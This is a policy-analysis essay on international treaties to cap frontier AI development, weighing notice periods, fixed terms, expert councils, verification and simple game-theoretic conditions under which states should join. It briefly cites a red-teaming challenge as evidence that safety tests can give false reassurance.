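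But a short notice period also gives the other members less time to react to a state that leaves for its own advantage. That state could prepare its facilities in secret and start training as soon as the four months ended. The notice would protect the others only if they could prepare just as quickly, or if inspectors could detect the preparations early.

The five-year limit creates another problem, because developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing for a burst of development. A state that wants the limits to end also has little reason to agree to good conditions, since the agreement appears to end anyway if the parties can't agree to extend it. Deadlock under Finke's plan therefore favors those who want to resume development, whereas it favors restraint under Scher and colleagues' proposal. This makes Finke's plan easier to join but less protective if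 the evidence is still unclear after five years.

### Can states agree on what would count as safe?

All three proposals require states to judge evidence at some point. Finke considers accuracy the most important quality of a condition for raising the cap, followed by respect for sovereignty, ease of verification, and precedent. These qualities often conflict. For example, it is easy to verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe.

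A council of experts could give a more accurate judgment. It might estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the limits, or decide whether researchers have solved a set of specific problems. But governments could disagree with the council about how much unemployment matters compared with rogue AI, or find it too cautious or too lax, so some governments would hesitate to join an agreement that gave it the final say.

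States could also rely on practical tests, but these can give false reassurance. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours in total trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. States that raised a treaty's cap after the first test would have done so too early.

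A period without serious incidents is also weak evidence that larger systems are safe, because only systems within the cap would have been in use. And anyone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

Finke assumes that governments which sign such an agreement will take the danger about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, because otherwise they would not be negotiating. That is reasonable for designing a treaty, but the reasons governments gave in 2026 suggest that the United States, at least, does not yet take the danger that seriously. The plan therefore explains how cautious states could commit despite their uncertainty, but not how a less cautious state would come to want to.

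### A state that has to decide now

The answer depends on which state it is. Suppose first that it is one of two leading states, and that γ is either 0.3 or 0.9, as in the earlier two-state example. Suppose also that each leading state can check whether the other complies, and that research will reveal γ whether or not they restrain themselves.

If the chance of high harm is p, the two states together gain an average of 0.8(1 − p) − 1.6p per period by carrying on, and nothing by restraining themselves. If they can decide again once they know γ, joining now does not affect what they can do later, so the choice depends only on whether restraint is worthwhile in the meantime. It is worthwhile for risk-neutral states if p is above one third, and for states with ρ = 2 if p is above about 6 percent. A government that thinks the danger is real but improbable could therefore have good reason to join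 at once if it is cautious, and to stay out if it isn't.

A fixed term complicates the decision. Suppose p is one half and risk-neutral states sign for five years. Until they learn γ, the treaty makes them better off by 0.4 per year on average. For the rest of the term, it makes them worse off by the same amount, because they can't act on good news. Without discounting, they should wait if they expect to learn γ within two and a half years. But under the general law of treaties, the parties can end an agreement at any time if all consent. Two identical states would both consent if the harm proved low, so a fixed term need not be a reason to wait. It becomes one if a state fears that the other would hold it to the agreement to keep an advantage.

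The assumption that each state can check on the other does much of the work here. In Abraham and colleagues' race, let q be the chance that the rival really holds back, whatever the first state does. With the earlier numbers, the first state should hold back only if

q > 1.6/c

If the harm from a catastrophe, c, is 2, a state has to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival is restraining itself before it does the same. If c is 3, about 53 percent is enough, and if c is 10, 16 percent is enough. So a state that considers the danger serious may still be right to put off restraint until it can verify what its rival is doing. It would be waiting for reliable inspections and chip tracking, and more research on how dangerous AI is would help only by changing c.

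That is a reason to delay the limits, though not necessarily the agreement. States could sign now and have the cap take effect only once inspectors have begun work in both countries. They would need to start building the inspection system at once, and a state that did not want the cap could slow that work down.

The case for waiting is stronger if the evidence will come soon, if states can get it without much risk, or if a treaty would be hard to revise. It is also stronger if safety research needs more advanced systems than the cap would allow, because the cap would then delay the evidence. The case for joining is stronger if disaster could happen during the wait, if negotiations will take years anyway, or if one state may soon be so far ahead that it no longer sees a reason to agree. Governments have little reliable evidence on most of these points, and the models give no basis for choosing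 what to assume without it.

A state that builds no frontier AI gives up little by joining an agreement, and its own restraint changes little, as was true of the small island states that ratified Kyoto early. The exceptions are states that make chips or the machines for producing them, such as South Korea and the Netherlands. A cap on computing power is much easier to enforce if these states join, because an outsider trying to catch up would probably have to buy from them.
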